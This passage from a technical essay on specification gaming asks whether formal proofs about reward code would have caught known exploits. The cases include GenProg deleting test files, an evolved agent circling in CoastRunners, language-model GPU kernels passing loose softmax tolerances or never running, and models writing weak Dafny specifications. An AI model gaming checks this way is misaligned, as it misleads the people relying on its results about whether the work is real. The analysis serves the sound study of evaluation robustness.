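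The same thing could happen in the delivery task. Suppose the designer wants to protect the parcel and subtracts F/1000 from the reward, where F is the force of the push in newtons. The simulator stores F as an unsigned 16-bit integer. With a starting distance of 10 m, a half-metre push at 50 N earns 0.05 − 0.05, or 0. A push of 65,536 N wraps around to F = 0, so it earns 0.05 if the parcel still moves half a metre. The reward function is exception-free for every F from 0 to 65,535, and only an analysis of the simulator would reveal the problem.

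An overflow alarm can also point to a fault that isn't the cause of the exploit. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. The player completed the first level in a particular sequence, which triggered a bug that stopped the game from advancing but let the player keep collecting points. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it wrapped around many times. An analyser that treats wrap-around as an error could have flagged the counter, but a larger counter would not have removed the exploit.

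In another case, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, where the physicists' model gave a very low energy. Whether the proofs would have caught this depends on the model's formula, which Lehman and colleagues do not give. If the formula divided by the distance between atoms, a proof of exception-freedom would have failed at distance zero. If it was finite there, all three proofs could have succeeded.

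### Failures outside the arithmetic

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Many opponents enlarged their stored board to include the chosen square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. If an opponent used one byte per square, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically would require about a terabyte of memory.

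The scoring rule counted wins, and no number in it overflowed. An attempt to prove that the opponents' programs stayed within a memory limit would have failed and exposed the weakness, but that property is not one of the three considered here.

A similar exploit occurred in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test code then gave every program a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues list this under misspecified fitness functions, although it also resembles a bug in the test code. Restricting which files the evolved programs could change would have prevented it.

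### Errors in the simulated physics

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored some of them on how well they swam. His simulator used Euler's method, the same simple time-stepping method as in the earlier sliding parcel example. This worked well for ordinary motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The twitching caused simulation errors that gave them extra energy, so they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

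A weight on a spring shows why fast motion causes more trouble. If it oscillates with angular frequency ω and the time step is h, then each Euler step multiplies its energy by

1 + ω²h²,

although a real spring without friction would keep its energy constant. With h = 0.01 s and ω = 1, the energy grows by about 1% in a second. With ω = 30, or about five oscillations per second, it grows by a factor of about 5,500.

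This growth is truncation error, so a tight roundoff bound for the simulator could still hold unless the specification described the exact motion.

An engineer could also try to prove that a creature's speed never exceeds a physically plausible limit. That proof would fail for Sims's simulator. But a sound analyser would probably fail to prove the limit for a correct simulator too, because its estimated ranges of possible values would widen over thousands of steps. A failed proof alone would therefore not show that the physics was wrong.

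Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. In one large step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. A cell falling at 1 m/s can sink up to 1 cm in a step of 0.01 s, but only 1 mm in a step of 0.001 s. If the corrective force is proportional to the depth, sinking ten times as deep gives the robot a hundred times the energy.

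All three proofs could also hold for this simulator, because it computed its collision rule correctly. Cheney's team fixed the problem by changing the rule for time steps, raising the minimum body size, and adding damping where a robot touches the ground.

### Formulas that reward the wrong behaviour

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored them on the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the resulting creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

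Both formulas measure heights correctly. For creatures of limited size, an engineer might have proved that either formula raises no exceptions, has a small rounding error and returns values within a finite range. Krcah discovered the somersaults by watching the creatures.

GenProg's best-known exploit also involves a correct calculation. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs asked it to repair a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as in order because it contains no number greater than the one after it. The test should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

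Krakovna and colleagues' essay on specification gaming describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Like the shuttling robot, it could earn the reward for progress again without further progress. A range bound on the reward for each block would not have prevented this.

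### Loose tolerances in GPU-kernel benchmarks

Several recent cases involve language models that write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a benchmark from Stanford, runs each kernel on random inputs, compares its output with that of a reference program, and measures how much faster it runs. According to Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, developers now also use the results of such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. *MKEvolve* (2026) gives the condition that every number in the output must satisfy:

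|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|.

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. The absolute tolerance can be too loose for softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Over 16,384 classes, a typical value is 1/16,384, or about 6 × 10^-5, so a kernel that returns only zeros can pass if atol is 10^-3.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) reports that the company's own agent wrote a kernel containing such a softmax. The kernel passed the check and appeared to run 104 times faster than the baseline. It had requested slightly more memory than the processor allowed, and some of its calculations used whatever values were already in memory. Its output was meaningless but close enough to the tiny correct values to pass. Wafer investigated because the speed was implausible, then added a test that requires repeated runs on the same inputs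 to give identical outputs.

Independent researchers have found the same weakness. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passed on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems. One was a softmax over 393,216 elements, where a typical value is about 2.5 × 10^-6 and the tolerance was 0.01. Two of the kernels in their own experiments benefited from this:

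- One divided each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately. Its values were about 384 times too large, but at roughly 0.001 they were still within the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues treated this kernel as their best result for two days.
- The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than the baseline. They investigated it only because such a speedup was physically impossible.

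These models were not being trained on the check, so the faults arose without any pressure to exploit it. How researchers found the faults also suggests that kernels with wrong outputs but believable speeds may go unnoticed.

The delivery bonus is also a tolerance test, since it accepts any distance within 5 cm of zero. If someone reuses the reward for a tabletop model in which parcels start 1 to 4 cm from the door, a robot that stands still collects the bonus on its first step. The code is still exception-free and accurate, and its rewards still have a finite range.

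Proofs about KernelBench's comparison would likewise have caught nothing, because an output of zeros satisfies the condition in exact arithmetic. But a roundoff bound for the softmax would have shown that the tolerance was far too loose. Rounding a value of 2.5 × 10^-6 to bfloat16 changes it by at most about 10^-8. If a kernel does its other calculations accurately in single precision, its total error is about the same, and the tolerance is a million times larger. Even if the kernel adds the 393,216 terms one after another in single precision, the usual worst-case bound on the sum's relative error is about 2.3%, which adds only about 6 × 10^-8 to the total error.

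A stronger approach would be to prove a roundoff bound for each submitted kernel, with the exact softmax as the specification. The two faulty softmax kernels would fail. Wafer's kernel would fail too, because its output depended on leftover memory, not only its inputs. This is one of the few cases where the designer can write down the intended output exactly. But somebody would have to translate each kernel into a form that an analyser accepts, and the translation would have to preserve the kernel's memory faults.

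### Why a tighter tolerance is not enough

A smaller fixed tolerance does not solve the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses a tolerance of 10^-3 because correct kernels that add numbers in a different order can differ from the reference by nearly 6 × 10^-4. But when *MKEvolve* tested part of a language model in bfloat16, an absolute tolerance of 10^-3 rejected every correct output, while 10^-2 missed two of five bugs.

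The right tolerance also depends on the inputs. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result can be close to zero, but the rounding error still depends on the size of the terms. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports that correct versions of one bfloat16 kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on another group.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) takes rounding into account more directly. For most number formats, its tolerance is at least

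ε_acc · √ℓ · (largest value in the reference output),

where ε_acc is the spacing between 1 and the next larger number in the format used for addition, and ℓ is an estimate of how many terms the kernel adds. If ε_acc · √ℓ is at least as large as the allowed relative error, the benchmark declares the problem ungradeable in that format. It also requires NaNs and infinities to appear in the same positions in both outputs. In a test with deliberately corrupted outputs, its tolerance accepted at most 7% of the wrong ones.

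To measure how much KernelBench's standard check misses, Du and colleagues inserted faults into correct kernels and counted only those for which they had found a valid input that exposed the fault. The check missed 16.9% of these faults overall, and 78.6% of those that affected numerical precision. It often missed faults because its test inputs were too limited. For example, some inputs were all between 0 and 1, so removing an operation that replaces negative inputs with zero changed nothing. Harsher inputs can cause correct kernels to be rejected, which happened 107 times with one set that Du and colleagues reconstructed from another paper. The percentages come from artificial faults, so they don't measure how often language models exploit the check.

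Some faults are unrelated to tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined a collection of accepted kernels and found 1,487 that passed KernelBench's standard check but failed a stricter verifier. Of these, 958 failed a test that uses no tolerance. One kernel, for example, reused the same output memory on every call, so a later call could overwrite an earlier result.

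In other tasks, a useless kernel can be correct. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an earlier review in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks. Some had outputs too small for the tolerance, and others had the same output for every input. The average of a softmax over n values, for instance, is always 1/n, so a kernel can return this constant without reading its input. The lab repaired many of these tasks. It also enlarged many problems to make their running times easier to measure, but a larger softmax has smaller outputs, so the same absolute tolerance is looser relative to them.

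### Rewards for speed

A proof about the scoring code would have caught one exploit of a speed reward. KernelBench computes speedup as a ratio of running times, so a recorded time of zero gives an infinite speedup, as Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. If the engineer allowed the recorded time to be zero, an analyser would raise an alarm at the division. Requiring a time above zero would remove the exception but would not ensure that the timer was right.

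Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained a model with a reward that has a range bound by design:

R = C + C · min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3),

where C is 1 if the kernel passes the correctness check and 0 otherwise. The reward always lies between 0 and 4. The limit reduces the effect of timing errors, but it does not distinguish real speedups from false ones. A kernel with a genuine speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2. Under this formula, the kernel that filled in 0.3% of its output would earn 4 if it passed the same tolerance check.

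Liu and colleagues also found that models could write a kernel and never call it, and still satisfy a rule that only required the answer to contain kernel code. They added a check that records which kernels run and marks an answer incorrect if none do. A static analyser could in principle detect an uncalled kernel, but none of the three numerical proofs requires the code to call a kernel.

### A verifier as the reward

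The model in *Re:Form*, which the first section described, exploited a sound verifier by writing weak specifications. When the reward came only from the compiler and the verifier, more specifications passed, but fewer were at least as strong as the reference specifications.

The researchers added a reward term for specifications that pass two further checks. A specification has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the result. The new precondition must allow every input that the reference precondition allows, and for all those inputs, the new postcondition must imply the reference postcondition.

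Suppose the reference specification for the delivery reward bounds the result between 0 and 1.5 under the usual input assumptions. A model could specify only that the result is at least 0. The verifier would correctly accept this, but the second check would reject it because a result that is at least 0 can still exceed 1.5. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality, though slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier. However, this reward depends on the reference, and in *Re:Form* another language model had written the references. In the delivery example, even the reference does not rule out shuttling.

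Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write programs that satisfied given specifications. The reward was 1 if the Dafny verifier accepted the program, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The training code also checked that the model had not changed the preconditions or postconditions. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

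Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of these problems and found that some specifications were too weak. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Another problem was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a function that already did this, so the program just called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them.

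Tan used another language model to rate how well each specification matched its task, and filtered the broader problem set, which included the original problems, from 2,334 to 1,149. On the filtered problems, average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The lower scores don't measure how much of the original improvement came from exploits, because the filter also removed easy problems and the broader set drew on more sources.

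For Tan's reward, the three numerical proofs would be trivial, since the code returns only 0, 0.1 or 1.

### Verdicts

| Case | What earned the reward | What happened | Would one of the three proofs have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | low stress during landing | an enormous force overflowed to zero | yes, exception-freedom for the simulator |
| Kernel speedup | reference time divided by kernel time | a recorded time of zero gave infinite speedup | yes, exception-freedom for the scoring code |
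| Carbon atoms | low energy | all atoms occupied one point | possibly, exception-freedom for the energy model |
| Q\*bert | points in the game | a level never ended and kept giving points | no, an alarm at the score counter would concern another fault |
| Tic-tac-toe | wins | distant moves exhausted opponents' memory | no, this needs a bound on memory use |
| Sims's swimmers | swimming performance | twitching gained energy from time-step errors | no, unless the roundoff analysis uses the exact laws of motion |
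| Cheney's soft robots | movement across the ground | collision corrections drove the robots along | no |
| Krcah's jumpers | height of the block that started lowest | creatures somersaulted | no |
| GenProg's sorting program | output in order | the program returned an empty list | no |
| CoastRunners | hitting blocks along the course | the boat circled and hit the same blocks | no |
| Softmax kernels | output within a fixed tolerance | wrong values passed because correct values were tiny | not for the scoring code, but a roundoff bound for the kernel would |
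| Uncalled kernels | correct output and speed | the model wrote kernels that never ran | no |
| Dafny specifications | acceptance by a verifier | the model wrote trivial specifications | no |
| Dafny programs | acceptance by a verifier | programs satisfied weak specifications | no |
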